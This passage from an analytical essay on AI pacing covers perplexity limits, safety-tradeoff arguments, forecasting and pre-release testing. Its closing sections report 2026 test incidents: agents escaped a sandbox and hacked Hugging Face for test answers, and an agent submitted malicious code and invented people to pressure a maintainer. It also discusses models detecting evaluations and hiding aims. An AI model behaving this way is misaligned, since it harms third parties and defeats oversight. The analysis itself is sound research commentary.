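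OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* does not propose a permanent ceiling and calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". In a commentary on it, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. His dismissal is too quick, since a limit could hold for years if nobody could demonstrate adequate safeguards. But if developers judged their own demonstrations, Downes would probably be right.

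A limit also needs a measure, and Pachocki (2026) had suggested one eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text one small piece at a time. Researchers can then give it new text and record the probability *p* it assigns to each piece that actually comes next. The average of −ln *p* is the model's loss, and *e* raised to the power of the loss is its perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts better. If the model always gave the correct piece a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8, the same as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options.

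Under Pachocki's proposal, laboratories could adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone. Unlike Aguirre's limits on computation, a limit on perplexity would not loosen as training became more efficient.

OpenAI's own figures also show a serious weakness in a limit on pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) points out that they show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's progress over that period came mostly from later stages of training, so a limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 would have allowed almost all of it. A limit might have more effect now, because pretraining has improved a great deal, starting with GPT-5.3.

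Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss figures, but he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The first is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems or completing tasks. Kaplan illustrated this with OpenAI's models, using Anthropic's overall capability scores. The table combines figures from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

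| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Roughly the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could cheat. At almost no cost, they could change how they train a model so that its measured loss is worse but the model is no weaker. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The limit could therefore move work from a stage that is fairly easy to measure to one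 where more goes wrong.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov estimated how much a perplexity limit would slow progress, using models whose weights are public. Among those trained to reason, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as capability at the open-weight frontier (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). If the leading companies followed the same pattern, two years of progress would take almost four years under a limit. Ivanov is unsure that they would, especially if a limit led them to put all their effort into other kinds of training. On these figures, a fixed perplexity limit would slow the growth of capability but not stop it at any particular level.

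Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Those measures are closer to what people fear, but they are probably harder to standardize across companies. Perplexity already has that problem, because different ways of dividing up text produce different scores.

### What a capability limit leaves open

Even a perfect measure of capability would not measure consequences, because nobody knows how much harm becomes possible at each level of perplexity. When OpenAI published its figures, Yudkowsky said that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear where on the scale. Pachocki himself says that an AI system can be very dangerous without surpassing people at everything, and that it is getting harder to know exactly how capable a system is.

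The same model can also do very different amounts of harm depending on how it is deployed. If a bank lets a model that drafts payment orders send the money too, the model can do more harm without becoming more capable. A limit on each model's capability does not limit how many copies a company runs or what powers it gives them. In the July incident, many agents working together did things that one agent might not have managed. Even if capability stayed constant, people could come to depend on AI until they could no longer manage without it.

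Still, a limit could exclude some harms. If designing a new pathogen takes more skill than any permitted model has, ordinary users can't get that help from a permitted model, however many of them try. But this works only if testers know roughly what level of skill is dangerous and can tell that every permitted model falls below it. Other harms depend on how many copies of a model there are or how much authority they have, and regulators would have to limit the copies and their authority directly.

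Slower growth in capability at least gives people more time to notice problems with the models they already have. That may be enough for those who think most mistakes are correctable, but anyone who wants to rule out a catastrophe in advance will need much more than slower progress.

### Climbing higher before the fall

A more awkward objection comes from within AI safety itself. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), the philosopher Herman Cappelen and colleagues argue that safeguards may make the eventual disaster worse. Think of a climber who is certain to fall at some point. Without good equipment, the climber slips near the ground and gets a bruise. With better equipment, the same climber gets much higher before falling and dies. The argument has three assumptions:

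1. AI systems will eventually fail dangerously, whatever safeguards they have.
2. The more powerful a system is when it fails, the more harm it is likely to do.
3. Safeguards tend to let systems become more powerful before they fail.

If all three are true, safety work has negative expected value. The third is particularly uncomfortable for supporters of pacing, because Altman and Brockman propose more or less that. Under their plan, a developer that demonstrates a safeguard gets permission to build something more powerful.

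The paper discusses three replies, which it calls optimism, mitigation and holism. Optimists deny the first assumption and say failure is avoidable. But suppose a system without safeguards would certainly fail and do 1 unit of harm, while safeguards lead people to build a system that would do 20 units if it failed. The safeguards reduce expected harm only if they bring the probability of failure below 5 percent. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safeguards can come close enough to perfection, particularly if systems keep getting more powerful.

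Mitigation means reducing the harm from a failure that happens anyway. For instance, hospitals could keep backup systems that work without AI, and software companies could fix the weaknesses that a rogue agent would exploit. Pachocki's case for defensive AI is partly a case for mitigation. Mitigation weakens the link between how powerful an AI is and how much harm it can do, though the defenses have to improve at least as fast as the systems they defend against.

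Holists consider safeguards together with everything else that affects the outcome, and hope for a lasting balance between AI's power and society's ability to contain it. The paper argues that any such balance will fluctuate and that AI may eventually become too powerful to contain. That is possible, but how soon it would happen depends on the size of the fluctuations, and a balance that lasted for centuries would be worth having.

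Supporters of slowing down can also object to the picture of a single fall. The July incident was a fall from fairly low down, and it helped change Amodei's mind about the speed of the whole industry. If such failures come early and people respond to them, a climber may learn to stop falling or decide to come down. The argument then applies mainly to safeguards that prevent small, visible failures without preventing large ones. Punishing a model for bad thoughts could be one such safeguard if the model learned to hide its aims. OpenAI tries to avoid this with its rule against supervising the chain of thought.

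The three assumptions also don't justify building powerful AI without safeguards. Someone who believed that every system must fail, and that more capable systems do more damage when they fail, would want developers to stop at the current level of capability. Supporters of pacing want to build more capable systems, so they have to show that failure can be avoided or its damage contained.

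## The case for building on

People who want to keep building more capable AI reject the lever argument for different reasons. Some agree that nobody can predict the effects but say this is no reason to stop, because stopping also has unpredictable effects and leads to deaths. Others think there will be time to correct most mistakes, because hospitals, companies and governments take years to change how they work, however quickly the models improve.

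### Printing, fire and "the plunge"

The economist Tyler Cowen argued for going ahead despite the uncertainty in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), an essay on the blog Marginal Revolution. He thinks most living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", with relative physical safety and no radical technological change. He expects AI to bring such change, and he thought Ukraine and Taiwan might soon end the relative safety.

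Cowen's main example is the printing press. Nobody in Gutenberg's time really knew what it would do. It made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and he suggests it contributed to Europe's wars of religion. He would still choose to have it "in a heartbeat". He thinks people were equally ignorant about fire and fossil fuels, and that nobody today can foresee the medium- or long-term results of AI.

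So Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism", which means treating every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. He also distrusts long chains of reasoning about AI disaster, because it is easier to describe how everything might blow up than how a complicated society would hold together. People who think about an unknown future for long enough therefore tend to talk themselves into pessimism.

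Cowen therefore accepts premise 2 of the lever argument almost completely, but he denies that holding back would be safer. He imagines someone asking whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land, and he answers that nobody has the option of staying on the ground because the old stability is ending anyway. He then considers whether people get something in return for the upheaval. He thinks AI might bring cheap intelligence, help against other threats to humanity, and a longer period of American leadership, while waiting could let China go first. He concludes that "we should take the plunge", though he supports alignment research and has funded some.

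A column published by Advisor Perspectives (2023) makes the same comparison, arguing that it would have been a mistake to stop or even slow down printing or electricity. It also objects to worried people opening the discussion by asking for the probability that AI destroys humanity, because zero is obviously the wrong answer and any other answer seems to call for great caution. This is a fair complaint against anyone who thinks that every nonzero risk is a reason to stop, though Häggström, for one, does not think that.

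### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander answered Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander had trouble finding a stronger version of Cowen's argument, so he tested three possible readings on an imaginary case in which astronomers spot a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

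On one reading, Cowen relies on a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases. Humanity has survived perhaps a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, so it will probably survive the next one. But there is no base rate for alien starships, and Alexander can choose other cases for AI. He says that a more intelligent human species has arisen from an earlier one about a dozen times and wiped out its predecessor each time, which gives a base rate of about 100 percent. His account of human evolution is debatable, but his point holds as long as the base rate depends heavily on which cases someone picks.

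Another reading is that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders looking for uranium, or the ship might be empty. But listing more possibilities does not make the ship safer. If it did, someone who listed a hundred possibilities and put the chance of death at 1 percent could halve it by thinking of a hundred more.

Finally, Cowen might mean that people should ignore a danger until someone proves it is real. Alexander compares this to the reasoning of doctors who said early in the coronavirus pandemic that there was no evidence the virus spread between people. Nobody had yet studied the question, so they could conclude very little from the lack of evidence.

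Alexander puts the probability of human extinction from AI at 33 percent and asks Cowen for a number. He also says that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50 percent probability. This rule has the same defect as the list of aliens, because it depends on the wording of the question. A person who knows nothing about the ship would have to give 50 percent each to "they are traders", "they are missionaries" and "they will kill us", which adds up to more than 100 percent. More usefully, he demands that anyone who calls extinction a "distant possibility" give reasons specific to AI.

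### What each of them establishes

Alexander shows that our ignorance about AI is no reason to think it is safe. He does not show that the risk is 33 percent, and he doesn't try to in that essay. If nobody knows much, confident pessimists and confident optimists should both make their estimates less extreme.

He also doesn't answer Cowen's best argument. Cowen says that every option is uncertain, including holding back, and that building AI at least offers large benefits, so he isn't inferring from uncertainty alone that everything will be fine. Since the very long-run effects of almost any act are unknowable, uncertainty about the distant future can't be a special objection to AI.

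But some uncertain options are more dangerous than others. A society that cannot avoid change could still build Aguirre's AI tools and decline to build superintelligence. Cowen needs a reason to think that building ever more capable AI is no more dangerous than the alternatives, and his agnosticism makes it hard to give one. He expects AI's good effects to considerably outweigh the bad and expects AI to help preserve American power, but he can't predict either if nobody can predict the medium-term results of a radical technology.

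He could appeal to history, in which radical technologies have usually been worth having. That record is evidence, but it is incomplete because people can look back only on technologies they survived. They would find a perfect record of survival whether or not they had been lucky.

Cowen also grants that people can predict the short term, if imperfectly. An engineer may be able to tell that a reactor design is likely to melt down without knowing how nuclear power will change the next century. If AI caused a catastrophe, it might do so within months of someone building the system, and predicting that is more like the engineer's task than like Gutenberg trying to predict the effects of the printing press. Irving is as uncertain as Cowen about the basic questions and wants a pause for that reason.

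### What delay costs

Roughly 60 million people die every year. If Amodei is right that AI could cure most major diseases within ten years, many people whom AI could have saved would die during a long delay. Their deaths would make delay an irreversible step too. AI might also lead to treatments that doctors can't offer today, such as regrowing the neurons that an Alzheimer's patient has lost or slowing aging.

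The economist Chad Jones points out that people now alive may miss these benefits if AI arrives decades later. Some who favor going ahead conclude that people alive today should, purely for their own sake, accept a fairly low risk of extinction, perhaps anything under 15 percent, but they agree that delay would make sense if the risk were above 50 percent. An 80-year-old with heart disease has much more to gain from accepting the risk than a healthy 20-year-old, who could wait twenty years and still benefit, though most 80-year-olds also care about what happens to their grandchildren.

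An estimate of the lives lost to delay also has to account for other ways of saving lives. Medical research would continue during a pause on general AI, and under many proposals so would work on specialized systems. The lives lost to delay are only those that more general AI would save and these other efforts could not. That might still be a very large number.

An advantage of a fixed-length delay is that people can roughly estimate the most harm it could do beforehand. Stopping for a year cannot cause more deaths than the world sees in a year, unless AI would also have prevented a war or a pandemic. An open-ended delay has no such limit, so the harm from delay is a much stronger objection to stopping until someone can prove superintelligence safe than to the six weeks by which Anthropic postponed its next model.

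*AI pause can be the best course of action*, an online post, argues that pausing can be right even if the probability of ruin is 5 percent, not only if it is above 50 percent. One reader replied that if an early campaign failed and GPT-5 and its successors then came out without causing anything terrible, the idea of pausing would become "a laughing stock" just before people needed it. GPT-5 did come out without a catastrophe. But in July 2026 more than a thousand people signed the AI employees' statement on pacing, so the earlier calls for a pause do not seem to have discredited the idea of slowing down.

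### Would it matter if AI replaced people?

Utilitarians hold that the best act is the one that produces the most well-being, no matter whose it is. Many effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, use reasoning of this kind to argue for delay. In its usual form, the argument has two steps:

1. Extinction would destroy nearly all the value of the future, so lowering its probability even slightly matters more than reaching a good future a few years sooner.
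2. Delaying AI lowers the probability of extinction, because researchers get more time to make it safe.

Some of their colleagues object that this reasoning works for an asteroid but not for AI. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave no civilization behind. AI systems that took over from humanity could build their own civilization, perhaps a very large one, and if they were conscious, their lives might be worth as much as human lives. An impartial utilitarian would then see the change as something like one generation replacing another. It would still be terrible for everyone alive to die, but people alive today would also lose the most from a delay. On this account, the usual case for delay implicitly relies on the non-utilitarian idea that the human species matters for its own sake.

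A commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias takes a similar position. The commenter thinks AI is unlikely to kill all humans soon and highly values a successful AI civilization, "even if it lacks humans".

The objection is right that there is a hidden assumption, but that assumption may be a good one. People don't need to compare the total well-being of humans and machines to think it wrong to kill eight billion people, or to gamble with their lives without asking them. Häggström's taxi passenger can likewise refuse the jump without a theory about the distant future.

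Even on utilitarian terms, the objection depends on AI systems having lives worth living, and nobody knows whether they would. Its proponents reply that nobody knows the opposite either, so people should suspend judgment. But that is a poor reason to risk an irreversible replacement. Someone who could not tell whether the successors would be happy, miserable or not conscious at all would want to find out first. The proponents also concede that a utilitarian could consistently support delay on the ground that AI would lack consciousness or cause enormous suffering, but they complain that supporters of delay rarely provide evidence for either claim.

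### Could a pause become permanent?

In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that a pause now would probably mean superintelligence is never developed, and that this would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Supporters of a pause usually assume instead that people could start again later. The essay appeared on November 30 on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long debated AI risk.

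In wolajacy's account, two forces drive AI progress. Moore's law, the long-running tendency of computer chips to improve, works slowly. The other force is the rapid growth of investment, which depends on cheap debt and on investors' confidence that progress will continue. AI progress no longer looks exponential, wolajacy says, once it is adjusted for the amount invested. If a pause frightened investors, they would withdraw their money, and it would be difficult to bring back. The result would be an "AI winter", a period in which funding and interest collapse, with only Moore's law left to drive progress.

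A pause might also last longer than anyone intended because governments kept extending it to avoid a sudden jump in capability. If chips kept improving while governments forbade large training runs, the first company to resume could produce such a jump by using all the extra computing power at once. But if investors left, as wolajacy worries, fewer companies would be buying chips and the jump would be smaller.

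In *Live disagreements with people around me*, published a few weeks earlier, Katja Grace (2026) rejects the worry that a stop would be permanent. She compares people with this worry to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if superintelligence is as valuable as its supporters think, future people will probably remember it and have the sense to return to it. She also considers the harm from too much regulation tiny compared with the harm from too little.

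The history of AI supports Grace's view that it would restart. Funding collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and recovered both times. A legal ban might be harder to reverse than a loss of interest, and Western countries built few nuclear power stations for decades after public opinion turned against nuclear power. But those countries kept the knowledge to build them and could still decide to build more. Moore's law also continues in wolajacy's own account, which suggests a delay of decades more than a permanent loss.

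But a delay of decades is permanent for anyone who dies during it. The essay reverses the title of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares to say that "if no one builds it, everyone dies". For people now living, this is true unless medicine finds another way to stop aging. So a long pause would do irreversible harm to individuals, but humanity could probably still build AI later, whereas extinction would kill everyone and rule that out. The closing-window argument is therefore a good reason to write an end date or a clear test into any pause, but it does not show that pausing and proceeding are equally final.

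### Slow institutions

The other case for building on starts from the fact that an AI model can improve much faster than an organization such as a hospital. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and consider the technology transformative. But they think how fast society changes will depend more on the speed of human and organizational change than on progress in capability.

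Kapoor and colleagues sort opinions about AI by whether a person takes its potential seriously and whether they take seriously the bottlenecks between a new capability and its effects. Many heads of AI companies take the potential seriously but largely ignore the bottlenecks, as when they predict a century of progress in a few years. Kapoor and colleagues say that some of the industry's fiercest critics make the same mistake and so concentrate on slowing the growth of capabilities. Other people treat existing professions and rules as fixed and try to protect them from AI. The "missing quadrant" is for people who take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously.

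Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine, where AI may find promising drugs much faster but clinical trials still take years, partly because of regulation and partly because an untested drug can hurt people. They want to ask whether regulators could speed up testing, for instance by doing some of it in computer simulations, rather than conclude from the delay, as some observers do, that AI will not matter much.

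In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also call "normal" despite their enormous effects. They reject treating AI as a separate species. They expect adoption to lag far behind invention, especially where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, most of the lever's effects will unfold slowly enough for people to watch and respond.

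Kapoor and colleagues want serious reform of institutions and a range of defenses, and they don't argue for building as fast as possible. Alignment is only one of those defenses, and they call resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected. A city with good backup power, for example, suffers less from an attack on its grid whether the attacker is a person, an obedient AI or a rogue one. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want safety to depend on keeping the models from people who would misuse them. Nielsen, who is far more worried about superintelligence, also thinks obedient AI is not enough if the world stays vulnerable.

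Their position would be hard to defend if AI began improving itself very quickly. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously but see a growing gap between tasks where a computer can easily check the answer and open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. Amodei, by contrast, wrote in September that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen. Both could be right, since AI can speed up research a lot by writing code and running experiments even while people still choose the questions. Alexander writes in *My AI Opinions* that he doesn't know how fast the process will eventually go and doubts that anyone else does. He says it could fizzle out for lack of computing power or "go vertical".

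### What bottlenecks hold back

Suppose, for example, that AI lets a company's developers write code three times as fast. The company will probably not release three times as many programs, and even if it did, customers might not want that many.

Writing code is only one stage in making a program. Somebody also has to figure out what customers want, check that the parts work together and fix what breaks. Customers then have to find the program and choose to use it. If AI speeds up one stage, work piles up at the next. The pile-up may be temporary, however, because companies can also use AI to check and test code.

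Bottlenecks like these slow ordinary work, where people want a good product and customers can ignore a bad one. They may not prevent sudden effects, because a bottleneck that limits current models may disappear when a later model can do the whole job.

Slow customers and careful reviewers are even less help against hostile uses of AI, because they limit only the harm that has to pass through them. A criminal who uses AI to break into a bank doesn't need the bank to adopt anything, and a faulty computer virus that works on one machine in ten may be good enough.

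### Harm that doesn't wait for adoption

In *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, Gabe and Shimi (2026) argue that destructive uses of a technology are generally easier to find than constructive ones, because destroying is easier than building. A new technology therefore brings a period of shock before laws and customs catch up. They think society can no longer absorb such shocks consistently, and give social media and engineered junk food as examples.

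Their examples are disputable, but they raise a problem for anyone who relies on slow institutions to leave time for correction. The time helps only if somebody uses it. Social media took years to spread, in full view of governments, and people still disagree about what to do with it. Aguirre's chief executive also comes to rely on AI slowly, and still ends up unable to switch it off.

The July incident at OpenAI is an example of AI causing harm without first being adopted by the organization it harmed. According to jefftk (2026) in *Why I'm Scared About AI*, the agents used a store of shared software as a message board, broke into the company Hugging Face and tried to hide their tracks. Hugging Face had not agreed to any of this. The incident shows that slow adoption by organizations cannot be the only protection. But the damage was small, and Kapoor and colleagues recommend resilience partly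 because they expect some defenses to fail, so the incident does not refute them.

The two cases for building on also weaken each other. If clinical trials slow new medicines more than a shortage of ideas does, delaying AI by a year will delay cures by less than a year, and fewer people will die because of the delay than Cowen's supporters suppose. If AI can instead remove the bottlenecks and cure most diseases within a few years, it can probably do harm just as quickly. Someone could still hold both views by expecting fast benefits and slow harms, but Gabe and Shimi give a reason to expect the opposite.

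Resilience takes time to build as well. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time" for shaping a technology's effects, but they object to using that time only to keep everything as it was.

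## How well the effects can be predicted

Premise 2 of the lever argument is that nobody can bound the effects of more capable AI beforehand. AI systems do surprise their makers, but surprises alone don't prove the premise, because damage can sometimes be limited without predicting its cause. A fuse, for example, works whichever appliance fails. Premise 2 is true only if AI has no comparable safeguard, or if nobody can tell in advance whether the safeguard will work.

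### Unpredictable moves and predictable wins

One theoretical argument comes from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*. Yampolskiy claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the actions of a smarter-than-human system, even knowing its final goal. The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
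2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

This rules out only perfect prediction. A weak chess player can often predict that a grandmaster will recapture a queen without being as good as the grandmaster. Yampolskiy agrees that people can predict better than chance.

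The paper also cites Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no program can correctly predict, from code alone, whether every other program will behave in some particular way, such as ever producing a certain output. Roughly, this is because someone could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of what was predicted.

Rice's theorem applies to very simple software as much as to AI, so it can't show that intelligence makes a program dangerous. It also doesn't stop people from proving things about particular programs, especially ones they wrote to be easy to check, or from restricting programs they don't understand. For example, a computer with no network connection can't send an email, whatever code it runs. But training produces billions of numbers that nobody designed to be easy to check, so AI developers have to rely mostly on tests and restrictions.

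Yampolskiy's own examples show that unpredictable steps can lead to a predictable result. The makers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, and AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, did not know which move their systems would make next. They could predict only that the programs would try to win, and they did. The paper also quotes Nielsen's argument that people can predict some things about a world with dominant AI, beginning with what the laws of physics forbid. Those laws still allow serious harms, such as an engineered pandemic.

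Board games are a favorable case for prediction because a chess program can only move pieces, and nobody minds how it wins. An AI agent with internet access can do far more, and the harm may come from how it reaches its goal. Yampolskiy points out that most paths to any desirable state of the world are unsafe or have bad side effects. The paper also borrows MIRI's idea that an agent may win with options people "didn't imagine, couldn't invent, and wouldn't understand". People in the tenth century could not have listed what people in the twentieth would be able to do, even though both had the same kind of brain.

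Someone can correctly predict that a capable system will finish its task and still have no idea what it will damage along the way. Bounding the damage requires limiting what the system can do. The rules of chess limit a chess program's moves, but an agent in the real world is limited only by the constraints that its developers and others have built.

### Trinity and Castle Bravo

Physicists faced a similar problem before Trinity, the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Some worried that the explosion would heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and that the energy released would spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a description of this as "the ultimate catastrophe". Physicists calculated whether it could happen before the test went ahead, and three Manhattan Project scientists summarized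 the calculations in a 1946 report.

A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air produces more energy than it loses. Very hot air loses energy mainly because its electrons give off radiation, which escapes since air is transparent. The three scientists compared the energy gained with the energy lost at each temperature. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the scientists made the most dangerous assumption wherever they were uncertain. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin became small at extreme temperatures, but to start a fire, a bomb would have had to heat a ball of air more than 50 meters in radius to those temperatures, and no bomb then under consideration could do so.

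They thought it unreasonable to expect a spreading reaction, but they could not rule out a more complicated way of burning. They wanted more research because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. They also warned that a reaction that died out within a few hundred meters might still do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination, so showing that the reaction would not spread did not rule out other kinds of harm.

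The Castle Bravo test went much worse. On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb with a new kind of fuel at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, its designers predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the actual yield was 15. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* reports that fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

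The fuel contained two kinds of lithium, and the designers assumed that only the lighter kind, lithium-6, would react. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* says lithium-6 made up 40 percent of the lithium, so the designers had not counted most of the lithium as fuel.

Before Trinity, physicists assumed the worst about a reaction they knew little about, whereas before Bravo they in effect assumed that another poorly understood reaction would contribute nothing. Their range of 4 to 8 megatons for Bravo covered only their uncertainty about the reactions they had thought of, so it was not a true bound. If they had treated all the lithium as fuel, the top of the range would have been much higher. The more careful Trinity bound held for Bravo, which was about 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb and did not ignite the atmosphere.

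Most estimates of the harm from AI are more like the estimate for Bravo than the one for Trinity. Physicists could calculate a worst case for Trinity because they knew what air is made of and that energy is conserved, so even their most pessimistic assumptions gave a finite answer. Nobody has a complete list of the ways an AI system could cause harm, and there is no obvious maximum for how persuasive it could be or how many software flaws it could find. Some quantities have a maximum, such as the number of copies a company can run on its chips, but they limit the harm only loosely.

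### Forecasts that were too low

People might still be able to forecast the effects of AI from experience, even if those effects are hard to calculate. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, co-founder of 80,000 Hours, published *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. It includes his own predictions, such as the first two in this table.

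| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest tasks AI completes 80% of the time, by METR's measure | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
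| AI solves a problem like those that carry a Millennium Prize | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP or employment | None yet (most forecasters) | None yet |

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, as did the general public. AI researchers did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, but someone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well.

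This record doesn't show that progress is unpredictable. Todd traces his errors to two mistakes. He didn't know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between it and the older one. He also didn't appreciate that an improvement from 2 to 4 percent on a test may be as large a step as 10 to 20 percent. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate. *AI 2027*, a scenario that assumed especially fast progress, has also been fairly accurate. Events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the speed it predicted.

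But a bound has to hold in the bad cases, and most of the misses were underestimates, as with Bravo. For three of Todd's five formal forecasts, the result fell within the range he gave. For the other two, progress was much faster than he predicted. A government that used the typical forecast to decide when safeguards had to be ready would have been late.

Performance on a new test can change even faster. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its puzzles, while the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard test setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Using only the standard setup would have underestimated the model's ability by a wide margin.

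The forecasts in Todd's list are also mostly about test scores and revenue. The one about effects on the wider economy was right, which supports Kapoor and colleagues' view that institutions absorb new capabilities slowly. None of the scored forecasts was about harm, and a regulator could not work out how many cyberattacks to expect from even a perfect forecast of next year's FrontierMath result.

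AI may soon make better forecasts. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people at ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. It is not yet known whether they can do as well at conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chance of another. An example is "What will happen if this company releases this model?" Answers to this question are hard to score because, after the release, nobody can observe what would have happened if the company had held the model back.

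### Testing a model that suspects a test

A developer can try to learn a model's effects by testing it before release, but the model may behave differently if it recognizes the test. The UK AI Security Institute tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it. In 96 percent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

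If a model behaves well after considering that it might be in a test, it may have done so because of the test, or it may have behaved well anyway. Only the second explanation gives testers reason to expect the same behavior after release. They can try to make their scenarios more realistic, but a more capable model will presumably be better at noticing what is still artificial.

Bad behavior in a test also has two explanations. The model may be willing to act that way toward actual people, or it may act that way only because it thinks nothing in the test is real. The two best-known AI incidents of 2026 both happened during tests and involved real people.

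### Two tests in July

The July incident at OpenAI began with a test of how well the company's models could attack software. According to OpenAI (2026), the models worked in an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service for installing software packages. The company had left its usual safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. It expected them to attack the practice targets inside the environment.

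The models instead found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test, then broke into its systems and took the answers. OpenAI concludes that the models were "hyperfocused" on the narrow goal of solving the test, and it calls the incident unprecedented.

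The attack lasted from July 9 to July 13, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped it, then disclosed it on July 16, before anyone had publicly identified the attacker. OpenAI says its security team discovered the unusual activity, but Reuters reported that OpenAI employees first saw signs of it on the weekend of July 18, after Hugging Face's disclosure. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that models are now capable "in so many dimensions" that people can lose track of one of them.

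In the second test, in late July, AISI researchers gave seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network and ran it 122 times. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that they deliberately allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. They did not expect the agents to use it against real people, but agents did so in 10 runs. In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure a volunteer maintainer, who refused the code.

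Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 runs. The behavior began on July 25. On July 28, a general security monitor detected unusual data leaving the system, and staff stopped every run within about an hour.

In both cases, the testers correctly predicted the model's goal because they had set it, but they didn't predict how the model would pursue it, and its methods caused the harm. AISI writes that the extent and severity of the behavior were beyond what it had anticipated. A critic could fairly reply that anyone who removes a model's safeguards and tells it to hack should expect hacking, and people had warned about this sort of behavior for years. But those general warnings weren't enough to predict how far a model would go or whom it would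 target.

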